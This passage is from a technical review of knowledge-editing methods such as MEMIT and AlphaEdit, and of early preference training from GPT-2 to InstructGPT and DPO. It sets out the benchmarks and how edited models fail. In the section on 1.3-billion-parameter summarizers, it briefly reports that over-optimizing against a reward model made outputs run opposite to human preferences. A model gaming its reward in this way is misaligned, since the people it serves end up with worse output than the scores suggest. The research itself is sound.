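C₀ = λ × (average of kkᵀ over the samples)

Since the average describes a single typical key, λ acts as the number of old keys. For GPT-J it is 15,000, so a batch of 10,000 edits has a total weight of the same order as everything the layer already stores. In the small example, the output would move only to (1.26, 1) if C₀ were ten times larger, and to (2.88, 1) if it were ten times smaller. As λ approaches zero, a single MEMIT edit to one layer approaches ROME's exact solution. In Meng and colleagues' tests, raising λ improved specificity and fluency but reduced efficacy and generalization, and the overall score was highest when λ was about 10,000.

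### Spreading a change over six layers

MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, where causal tracing had shown that MLPs play the largest role. For each fact, it first searches for a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream after layer 8 at the subject's last token. The search resembles ROME's, but it runs for 25 steps and limits the change to three quarters of the original vector's length.

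The next step divides the change among the layers. At layer l, the update aims to add

(z − h(8)) / (8 − l + 1)

where h(8) is the current residual stream after layer 8. Layer 3 therefore gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all that is left. After each update MEMIT runs the edited model again, because changing one layer alters the keys and outputs of every layer above it.

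Recomputing also lets later layers make up for the shortfall in earlier ones. Suppose each update achieves only 60 per cent of its share, as in the small example, and the other layers pass the change on unaltered. A gap of 6 shrinks to 5.4 after layer 3, 4.75 after layer 4 and 0.9 after layer 8, so the six updates close 85 per cent of the original gap.

Meng and colleagues compared five choices of MLP layers. Editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity, while edits to late MLPs or to attention were considerably worse. They take these results as support for choosing layers by causal tracing. The results support that choice on average, which is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that tracing a particular fact does not help predict where to edit it.

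Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion*, object that tracing can find only the layers that matter for the old answer, while an edit has to produce a new one. They applied the logit lens to 10,000 prompts in LLaMA 7B and found that, in the early part of the upper layers, the old answer's probability rose while the new answer fell in the ranking. Their editor changes both lower and upper layers, and they report that it did best in every test, with 1 to 10,000 edits on GPT-J and LLaMA 7B.

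### Ten thousand edits at once

The first large test used 10,000 true facts from the zsRE question set. A prediction counted as correct only if the model ranked the right answer first.

| GPT-J after 10,000 zsRE edits | Edited questions | Rephrased questions | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
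| ROME, one edit after another | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

After editing with MEMIT, the model answered 26.6 per cent of questions about unrelated facts correctly, compared with 27.0 per cent before editing. The loss of 0.4 points is within the margin of error of 0.5. ROME failed on this measure, scoring 0.9 per cent, because the edited model had lost nearly all the unrelated facts the original could recall. MEND left the model slightly worse at the questions the edits were meant to correct.

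The second test used false statements from CounterFact, in batches that grew from 1 to 10,000. MEND did well with one edit, but its performance had dropped sharply by six. With few edits, ROME generalized better than MEMIT but was slightly less specific, probably because ROME stores each new value exactly. The table gives the results for 10,000 edits. Fluency is lower when text is repetitive, and consistency measures how closely text about the subject resembles a Wikipedia article on the new answer.

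| Model and editor | Overall | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 22.4 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 67.6 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 15.9 |
| MEND | 23.1 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 31.1 |
| ROME | 50.3 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 3.3 |
| MEMIT | 85.8 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |
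| GPT-NeoX-20B, unedited | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 | 29.3 |
| MEMIT | 82.0 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 | 36.9 |

ROME's three scores of about 50 are no better than chance, because each score compares only two answers. Its consistency of 3.3 confirms that the model no longer wrote anything relevant to the subject. MEND's high specificity is misleading, since by this point its edits had almost no effect on the model. MEMIT lost about 10 points of specificity on GPT-J and about 11 on GPT-NeoX-20B, so it did some damage to neighbouring facts in both.

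Some relations were harder to edit than others. Every method had trouble changing an athlete's sport, for example. When a batch mixed two kinds of relation, the score stayed close to the average of their separate scores. In a more practical demonstration, Meng and colleagues added the results of the US elections of November 2022 to GPT-J. All the edits succeeded, and 94 per cent carried over to rephrased prompts. In another, they added the constellations of 289 stars, which raised the model's accuracy from 53 to 86 per cent.

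MEMIT took 7.4 hours to make the 10,000 edits on a single professional graphics card, compared with 12.3 hours for ROME, about half an hour for fine-tuning and 98 seconds for MEND. Most of MEMIT's time went to the separate searches for each fact's vector, which could run in parallel. Like ROME, MEMIT edits a fact in one direction only, so the same fact stated in reverse needs a separate edit.

### One batch or a long sequence

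The comparison between MEMIT and ROME varies both the editing method and whether the edits are made all at once or in sequence. MEMIT received all 10,000 facts before changing any weights, whereas ROME changed the model 10,000 times. Someone keeping a model up to date would usually have to edit in sequence, because new facts keep arriving.

Making edits one after another gives different results from making them in one batch, even with the same formula. After the first edit in the example, the matrix returns (2.2, 1) for the key (1, 1) and (0.8, 1) for the key (0, 1). A second edit should make the key (0, 1) return (0, 1). Applying the formula again with the same C₀ brings its output down to (0.4, 1), but also pulls the output for (1, 1) back to (1.8, 1), because C₀ describes only the original keys and so doesn't protect the first edit. Fitting both edits in one batch gives (2, 1) for the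 first key and (0.5, 1) for the second, with a slightly lower total error.

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, made long sequences of CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one at a time and never to the same subject twice. Along the way, they checked whether new edits still worked, whether earlier ones survived, and how well the model did on four ordinary language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review.

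ROME damaged the model in two phases. At first almost every new edit succeeded, but specificity fell steadily and the model gradually lost earlier edits. Then, between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit ruined the model. The model lost nearly all previous edits, failed at the language tasks and no longer responded properly to new edits. Gupta and colleagues call this a disabling edit. On average, such an edit moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal one, and it also ruined the model when they applied it to an unedited copy.

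They describe disabling edits as a fundamental limitation of ROME, but its code may be part of the cause. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a revised version because the original implementation handled keys inconsistently. Their results show that long sequences of edits were still unsafe with the revision.

MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. When Gupta and colleagues used it to make 2,000 edits to GPT-J, one at a time, the model suddenly collapsed after about 1,400. Before that, it forgot about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME and kept its performance on the language tasks. GPT-2 XL was less robust and lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed. No single edit caused the collapse with MEMIT, since making the final edit first did no such harm. The weights of the edited layers had kept moving away from their original values,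 and the distance jumped when the model failed. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the edited layers eventually become incompatible with the rest of the network. The timing of the jump supports this, but it does not show which changes in the weights do the damage.

They left batches for later research, so their results do not contradict the 10,000-edit test. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested an intermediate case, using MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J in 20 batches of 100. Efficacy was 98.6 per cent, about the same as for one batch of 10,000, but specificity fell to 63.6 per cent and fluency to 546, compared with 73.7 per cent and 620 for the single batch.

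### Distorted representations

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason why changing one fact should harm others, which weight drift does not explain. It suggests that a model stores related things in a geometric arrangement, and that an edit distorts the whole arrangement to move one item. For example, many models represent the months of the year roughly as a ring, and moving one month to a new place on the ring may displace the others.

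They tested this in a two-layer transformer trained on an artificial world with 2,048 entities, arranged in three different circular orders. Its facts state which entity comes one to four places before or after another. The trained model recalled these facts and also inferred some that it had never seen, and its internal vectors formed rings. To measure distortion, the researchers compared the distances between all pairs of entity vectors before and after an edit:

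distortion = ‖D after − D before‖ / ‖D before‖

where D is the table of distances. They then used ROME to insert false facts. When the new answer was one place away from the old one, accuracy on facts from a circular order that the edit should not have affected fell by about 2 points. When it was two places away, accuracy fell by 67 points. For the edited order, distortion rose from 1.8 to 21.9. Even correcting a fact that the model had learned wrongly cost about 22 points of accuracy on average. Across edits, distortion explained about 90 per cent of the variation in lost accuracy, and Nishi and colleagues report that distortion also grew with distance under other editors.

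To test whether this happens in a real language model, they used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about the order of the months into Llama 3 8B, in batches of four. The further the new answers were from the correct ones, the more the ring of months lost its shape and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test.

The explanation fits these results, but larger errors may also require larger changes to the weights, which could separately distort the ring and harm the model's reasoning. Nishi and colleagues do not claim a formal proof. Every fact in their artificial world is also closely tied to many others, which probably makes these facts more fragile than facts about unrelated people and places.

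### AlphaEdit and the directions that old facts leave free

MEMIT trades accuracy on old associations against accuracy on new ones. Fang and colleagues try to avoid the trade by changing the matrix only in directions that the old keys do not use. These directions form the null space of the old keys. If P is the matrix that projects onto it, then PK₀ = 0, so adding ΔP to W leaves the output for every old key unchanged:

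(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

In the earlier example, both diagonal entries of C₀ were above zero, so the old keys left no direction free and AlphaEdit could not make the edit. Suppose the entries are 2 and 0 instead, so the old keys use only the first direction. AlphaEdit can then change the output for the new key (1, 1) through the second direction, while the output for (1, 0) stays exactly the same.

The full update adds two terms. One keeps the change small, and the other protects the keys of earlier edits, K_p:

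Δ = RKᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

In this formula, Δ already includes the projection. In the example, Δ moves the output for (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (2, 1), halfway to the target.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than the equation implies. Fang and colleagues estimate the old keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, so the method cannot protect anything that this sample misses. Hardly any direction in a real model is completely unused, so they also count a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01.

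The table compares the two methods after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 | 477 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 | 598 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 | 546 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 | 619 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 437 |
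| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 622 |

On GPT-J, AlphaEdit mainly reduced the side effects of edits that already worked. Llama 3 learned the facts with AlphaEdit but scored close to chance without it. AlphaEdit also kept Llama 3's scores on six general language tasks at their original level after 3,000 edits, while the scores of models edited with the other methods approached zero after 2,000. Even with AlphaEdit, Llama 3's specificity fell by more than 20 points from 89.5 per cent before editing.

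The MEMIT rows also show that the choice of model matters a lot. A researcher who tested MEMIT only on GPT-J would have expected 2,000 edits in batches to succeed, but on Llama 3 they mostly did not.

### When the model has to write the answer itself

Most of these scores come from comparing the probabilities of two given answers, but users see the text that the model writes. Gupta and colleagues found a large gap between probability comparisons and tests of generated text. They edited facts in zsRE's question form and then prompted the model with an unfinished sentence. In about 70 per cent of cases, the model completed the sentence wrongly even though the edit had succeeded on the question. After one edit, GPT-2 XL answered a question about Herb Pomeroy's college with Harvard, but completed "Herb Pomeroy attended the college of" with Oxford.

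Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three established question-answering datasets, and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Under the usual scoring, six editors scored about 96 per cent on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When Llama 2 7B Chat had to answer normally, the average was 38.5 per cent.

The usual scoring helps the model in several ways. With teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of an answer after being given the correct earlier tokens. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola", the model sees "Horacio" before predicting "Coppola", even if it would have started with another name. The test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer and gives credit for partly correct answers. Yang and colleagues removed these aids in turn, using 3,000 questions and single edits to Llama 3 8B.

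| Test conditions | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| With task instructions before the question | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Without teacher forcing | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| With another model judging the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| With the model deciding where to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The last step caused the largest drop for both editors. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One correctly answered that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", but then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

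A base model such as Llama 3 8B tends to continue a text anyway, so some of this may have little to do with editing. That can't be the whole explanation, because MEMIT also scored only 55.2 per cent on Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been trained to answer questions. The overall average of 38.5 per cent understates MEMIT's performance, since it includes an editor that scored 1.2 per cent. The model had previously failed every question in the test, so correcting just over half of them is a real gain. A simple form of fine-tuning did slightly better on the chat model, at 61.1 per cent.

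Making edits one after another gave far worse results. After 1,000 single edits, MEMIT's success rate on normal answers was 0.2 per cent on two of the models and zero on the third, and all three had lost their unrelated facts. Fine-tuning kept 40.5 per cent of its edits on average but also destroyed most unrelated knowledge. MEMIT did best with all 1,000 edits in one batch. On Llama 3, however, neither MEMIT nor fine-tuning got above 30 per cent for 1,000 edits at any batch size. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits in five batches of 20, each new batch damaged the earlier edits and was less successful than the one before.

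These collapses came earlier than the one Gupta and colleagues saw in GPT-J after 1,400 edits. The models and questions were different, and producing a correct answer is harder than preferring it to one alternative. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit, so its high scores have not been checked against this harder test.

### Editing in practice by 2026

Evidence from 2026 still counts against weight editing as a way to keep a model up to date, and by then researchers had made the tests harder. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) calls sequential editing one of the most practically significant tasks in the field.

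*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) also requires an edited model to keep its general abilities, which the original tests of ROME and MEMIT did not measure.

Even editors designed for these problems have trouble with short sequences of edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces RoSE, an editor for making several changes to the same subject, and compares it with AlphaEdit and two methods built for long sequences. On an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, RoSE led the others up to 20 consecutive edits, with an overall score of 67.3 per cent. Its score was 59.2 per cent at 40 edits, and the researchers conclude that longer sequences need a further extension of the method. Repeated edits to one subject are an especially hard case, but keeping a model up to date would require them.

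Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, update a model's answers without changing its weights. Their system, LightEdit, retrieves relevant new facts, adds them to the question and lowers the probability of the model's old answer during generation. They report that it outperforms existing editors for long sequences of edits on three benchmarks, including zsRE and CounterFact. They tested their own system, but their result agrees with an earlier finding by Cohen and colleagues that stating a new fact in the prompt worked better than writing it into the weights with ROME.

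## Preference training on small models before 2023

Preference training changes how a model responds in general, while ROME and MEMIT change what it states about particular facts. Some research on preference training used models much smaller than the largest InstructGPT model, which had 175 billion parameters. In 2019, OpenAI researchers changed the writing style of a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by training it on human preferences. At 1.3 billion parameters, models trained this way wrote good summaries. Small models had more trouble as general assistants. People preferred the trained versions, but training lowered the models' scores on other tasks.

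### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training fits a reward model to people's choices between answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The answers being compared usually come from the starting model, and the people comparing them are usually paid contractors.

The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with the unembedding replaced by a layer that outputs one number. Call its score for answer y to prompt x r(x, y). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained it on pairs of answers with the loss

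loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If two answers score 2 and 1, the reward model gives the first a 73 per cent chance of being the human choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person did choose it and 1.31 if not. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

To train the language model, researchers let it write an answer and score it with the reward model. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model has seen only a limited range of answers, so its score for very unusual text may be meaningless. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

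R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the answer, and ρ(y|x) is the starting model's probability for the same answer. The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the trained model's answers is the KL divergence between the two models. If β is 0.1 and training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that without the penalty, their model strung together words such as "easily" and "instantly" without forming sentences.

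They also give the distribution that would maximize the total reward:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

The ideal model thus reweights answers that the starting model could already give. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1. Under the ideal model, the better answer is 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.1. In practice, PPO learns only from answers that the model writes. If a small model gives a good answer once in a million attempts, training will rarely have one to reinforce.

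### GPT-2 in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues gave GPT-2 four tasks. Two were to continue passages from novels, one in a positive style and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Labellers chose the best of four outputs, so the loss used the four-way version of the pairwise formula.

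The style tasks needed little data. Labellers preferred continuations from models trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for sentiment and 86 per cent for description. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons beat those trained on 5,000 only 52 and 53 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. Labellers also preferred the sentiment model trained on human labels to one trained on a product-review classifier's scores in 77 per cent of cases.

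For summaries, the researchers used up to 60,000 labels per dataset and kept collecting comparisons as the model changed. The table shows how often labellers preferred the resulting model's summaries to each alternative.

| Alternative | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before this training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
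| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

A model of this size wrote summaries mostly by copying, taking whole sentences from the text 71 per cent of the time on TL;DR and 98 per cent on the news articles. Its summaries were apparently better than those written by people, but worse than those produced by a rule that copies the opening of the text.

Copying is an easy way to be accurate. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the preference-trained model's summaries from each dataset and found 26 and 29 accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained on human-written summaries, which often mixed up names. The researchers had told labellers to penalize inaccuracy but had given no instructions about copying. These instructions do not explain why labellers preferred copied sentences even to human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that some labellers looked for copying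 because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy.

Agreement rates on TL;DR also suggest that the labels were a problem. Two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four 61 per cent of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 38 or 46 per cent of the time (the paper gives different figures in different places). Guessing would give 25 per cent. The researchers concluded that data quality was the limiting factor. The model was clearly capable of learning what the labellers rewarded, but the researchers did not train a larger model on the same labels, so they could not rule out that size also mattered.

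### Better summaries at 1.3 billion parameters

In the follow-up study, Stiennon and colleagues addressed the labelling problem by giving labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and by collecting comparisons in large batches so that they could check quality between rounds. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time on pairs of summaries, slightly more often than researchers agreed with one another. The final TL;DR dataset had 64,832 comparisons.

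"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" used human preferences to train two GPT-3-style models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, that had already been trained on human-written summaries. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model about ten times larger trained only on human-written summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better, at about 65 per cent after a correction for its longer summaries.

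The comparison with 2019 does not isolate the effect of better labels, because the researchers also changed the model, the starting point and parts of the algorithm. They found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its parameters raised it by about 1.8.

A better reward model can still fail if training optimizes too strongly for its scores. In training with an earlier reward model and progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model, summaries first improved and then got worse, until the scores ran opposite to human preferences.

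### General assistants

Unlike a summarization model, an assistant has to handle almost any request. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) studied how far this ability depends on model size, using seven Anthropic models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their simplest method was to put 14 invented conversations with a polite, accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's request, without changing any weights.

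On two Python coding tests, this prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it slightly lowered accuracy at every size. The prompt also reduced toxic language in response to toxic text, with greater reductions in larger models. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confuses small models. Some of the apparent performance loss from preference training may therefore come from asking a small model to act as an assistant.

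Anthropic then ran the full procedure on models of the same seven sizes. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 from conversations in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. On seven standard benchmarks without examples in the prompt, training lowered the average score of the small models and raised that of the 13-billion and 52-billion parameter models. Training also lowered the small models' scores on coding tests and modestly raised the large models' scores. The researchers warn that extrapolating from small models alone would lead to the wrong conclusion.

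But the small models had a disadvantage unrelated to their ability. Nearly all the comparisons involved text from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models had seen few answers like those small models write. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the smaller models' lower benchmark scores and unstable training. Even so, workers preferred the trained versions of models more than fifty times smaller than the largest. The paper does not include an experiment with comparisons drawn from the small models' own answers, which would show how much of the loss comes from size.

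In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to produce InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked four to nine model outputs at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. On requests from OpenAI's customers, labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions.

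The result measures which answers people prefer, and GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task at all. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, for example, it wrote more requests for stories. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model was the only InstructGPT size to do slightly worse than an equally large GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its training also relied on a larger model, because the researchers used 6-billion-parameter reward models at every size.

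Preference training also lowered InstructGPT's scores on public tests of reading comprehension, translation and common sense. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by continuing next-token training on the pretraining data during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's procedure did not include this step, which might have reduced the losses in its small models.

| Study | Models trained on preferences | Human data |
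|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774M | 5,000 to 60,000 four-way choices per model in the main results |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 1.3B, 6.7B | 64,832 comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3B, 6B, 175B | example answers for 13,000 prompts, rankings for 33,000 |
| Bai and colleagues | seven sizes, 13M to 52B | about 162,000 comparisons |

### What outsiders could use by the end of 2022

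OpenAI published code for the 2019 method and some of the labels and trained models. The public code worked only with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, while the labels came from experiments with the larger model. Stiennon and colleagues released their full set of summary comparisons and code for running their 1.3-billion-parameter models. In 2022 Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons. Outside researchers could use these comparisons with an open model such as GPT-2 or GPT-J, though the answers being compared came from other, often much larger models.

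Before training reward models on purpose-made comparisons, Askell and colleagues trained them on public data that already records people's judgments, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia. This reduced the number of purpose-made comparisons they needed. The gains were clearest for large models, but smaller ones benefited too.

By late 2022, a group without its own labellers could run preference training on a small model, but it could not reproduce InstructGPT because the GPT-3 weights and the prompts from OpenAI's customers were not public.

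### What limited the small models

The base model's ability was the main limit on training some behaviours. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence.

| Model | 350M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

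InstructGPT's extra training did not make up for size in learning from written feedback, so researchers studying this had good reason to use the largest model available. The style and summary experiments could use much smaller models, and label quality seems to have limited them more than the model did.

Labels were expensive as well as hard to get right. The summary dataset took labellers thousands of hours, and researchers spent much of their own time on quality control. These costs hardly depend on the size of the model, so using a small model did not save as much money in preference research as it did in reading internal activations. Once the comparisons were public, though, other groups could reuse them.

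Larger models needed more computation and memory for preference training. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues used separate networks of equal size for the language model, the reward model and a value function that predicts future reward, and the drift penalty also requires the starting model. At four bytes per parameter, these four networks occupy about 107 gigabytes, before counting the working memory needed for training. For the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, they would need about 12 gigabytes. The two training stages of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train its base model, GPT-3.

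Preference training was difficult to engineer at any model size. Ziegler and colleagues had to coordinate labelling, reward-model training and reinforcement learning in one system, and a fault in any part stopped the rest. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty. The model kept writing fluent English but learned to produce the text labellers rated worst, which was sexually explicit. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

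Starting from a tuned model helped, but it seems to have been the easiest part of preference training to omit. GPT-2 learned its style tasks without human-written answers to imitate, although it had extra training on novels. Bai and colleagues also used no example answers from contractors, starting instead from models trained to behave as if the 14-conversation prompt were always present.

Later work made the procedure much simpler. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the formula for the ideal trained model. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities:

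r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x

The extra term cancels when the pairwise loss subtracts one answer's reward from the other's, which leaves

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen|x) / ρ(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / ρ(rejected|x)))

Researchers can minimize this loss directly on existing comparisons. They need no separate reward model or value function, and the language model does not have to write new answers during training.

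One experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* used GPT-2 large, the same size of model as in 2019, to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so the researchers knew the true reward and could measure how much each algorithm gained for a given amount of drift from the starting model. For summaries, the paper reused the human comparisons from 2020. For dialogue, no tuned starting model was available, so the researchers made one by training an ordinary language model on the preferred answers alone. They used GPT-4 in place of human judges for much of the evaluation.

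These choices avoided new human labels and most of the engineering, and they did not require a larger model. This suggests that labels and engineering had been the main obstacles to studying the training method. The film-review experiment is weaker evidence about assistants, because classifying a review as positive is far simpler than judging whether an answer is helpful and harmless.

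## Why interpretability could use small, untuned models

The main interpretability and editing work of 2020 to 2022 mostly did not need human comparisons of answers or a model that could write answers worth comparing, both of which preference training needs.

| Case | Models | Institutions | Behaviour | How researchers scored it | Reported work or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | none (a blogger) | predicting the next token | rank and probability of tokens at each layer | one run per text, no training |
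| Induction heads | 34 models, up to 13B | Anthropic | repeating earlier text | loss late in a text minus loss early on | over 50,000 head ablations |
| Name task (IOI) | GPT-2 small (124M) | Redwood Research, UC Berkeley | choosing the right name | logit difference | four runs per path and sentence pair |
| Causal tracing | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | MIT, Northeastern, Technion | recalling a fact | probability of the right answer | ten noisy runs per restored value |
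| ROME | GPT-2 XL (1.5B), GPT-J (6B) | MIT, Northeastern, Technion | stating one changed fact | new answer's probability against the old one's, plus 15 volunteers | about 2 seconds per edit |
| MEMIT | GPT-J (6B), GPT-NeoX-20B | MIT, Northeastern, Technion | stating thousands of changed facts | new answer's probability against the old one's | 7.4 hours for 10,000 edits to GPT-J |

Small base models were enough for five plausible reasons. The models already showed the behaviours being studied, researchers could use token probabilities instead of human judges, the experiments were short, access to weights mattered more than the models' ability, and the aim was to explain a mechanism, not to build a good assistant. Each reason is partly right, but some explain only why the models were small and others only why they were untuned.

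### Behaviours that base models already had

Next-token training is enough to teach a model to copy repeated text, choose between two names and complete a well-known fact. Tuning GPT-2 small to be an assistant would not help a researcher understand how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

But base models lacked some behaviours, and small ones lacked more. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 22.2 per cent of the zsRE questions that Meng and colleagues used. For *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick wanted to study a task in which the model reads about three coloured objects and gives the colour of one. GPT-2 small did so poorly that they moved to GPT-2 medium. Even that model scored only 49.6 per cent, when picking one of the three colours at random would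 score 33.

Multiple-choice questions required a much larger model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam-style questions. They scored the models once on the letter of the answer and once on its text.

| Chinchilla size | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
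|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but could not match them to letters. Lieberum and colleagues also made up questions that only required finding the option that contained a given token, and again only the largest model beat chance. So this behaviour required a large model but not tuning, since Chinchilla is a base model. They suspect that the skill is not inherently hard and that smaller models lack it because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data.

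### Scores that need no human judge

Measuring a logit difference takes one run of the model and no human labeller. It can also show changes too small to alter the output. If removing a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.2, the model still writes "Mary", but the researcher has measured an effect of 0.3. Path patching ranks heads by effects like this, which human ratings of the output could not detect.

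However, tuned models produce logits too, so measuring logits explains why the research needed no raters but not why it used base models. Relying on logits also hid some failures, such as ROME's loss of fluency and the edits that failed once a model had to write its own answer. This matters less for a circuit, where the claim is about the logits, than for an editor that is supposed to change what the model writes.

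### Short experiments on one or two graphics cards

Path patching uses two runs to store the values for a pair of sentences, then two more to test each head. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes 290 runs per pair, or 58,000 runs for 200 pairs. Each run covers only about 15 tokens and the model is tiny, so the total compute is manageable. Causal tracing also requires many short runs. An eight-token prompt in GPT-2 XL has 384 combinations of token and layer, so testing each combination with ten noise samples takes 3,840 runs.

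The editing methods also need optimization, but only 20 to 25 steps per fact. MEMIT took 7.4 hours, 6.5 to find the 10,000 new vectors and 0.9 to change the weights. Meng and colleagues fit the GPT-J experiments on one 48-gigabyte graphics card but needed two for GPT-NeoX-20B, one to run the model and one for the editing calculations. For comparison, reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer of 2020 took about 320 GPU-days.

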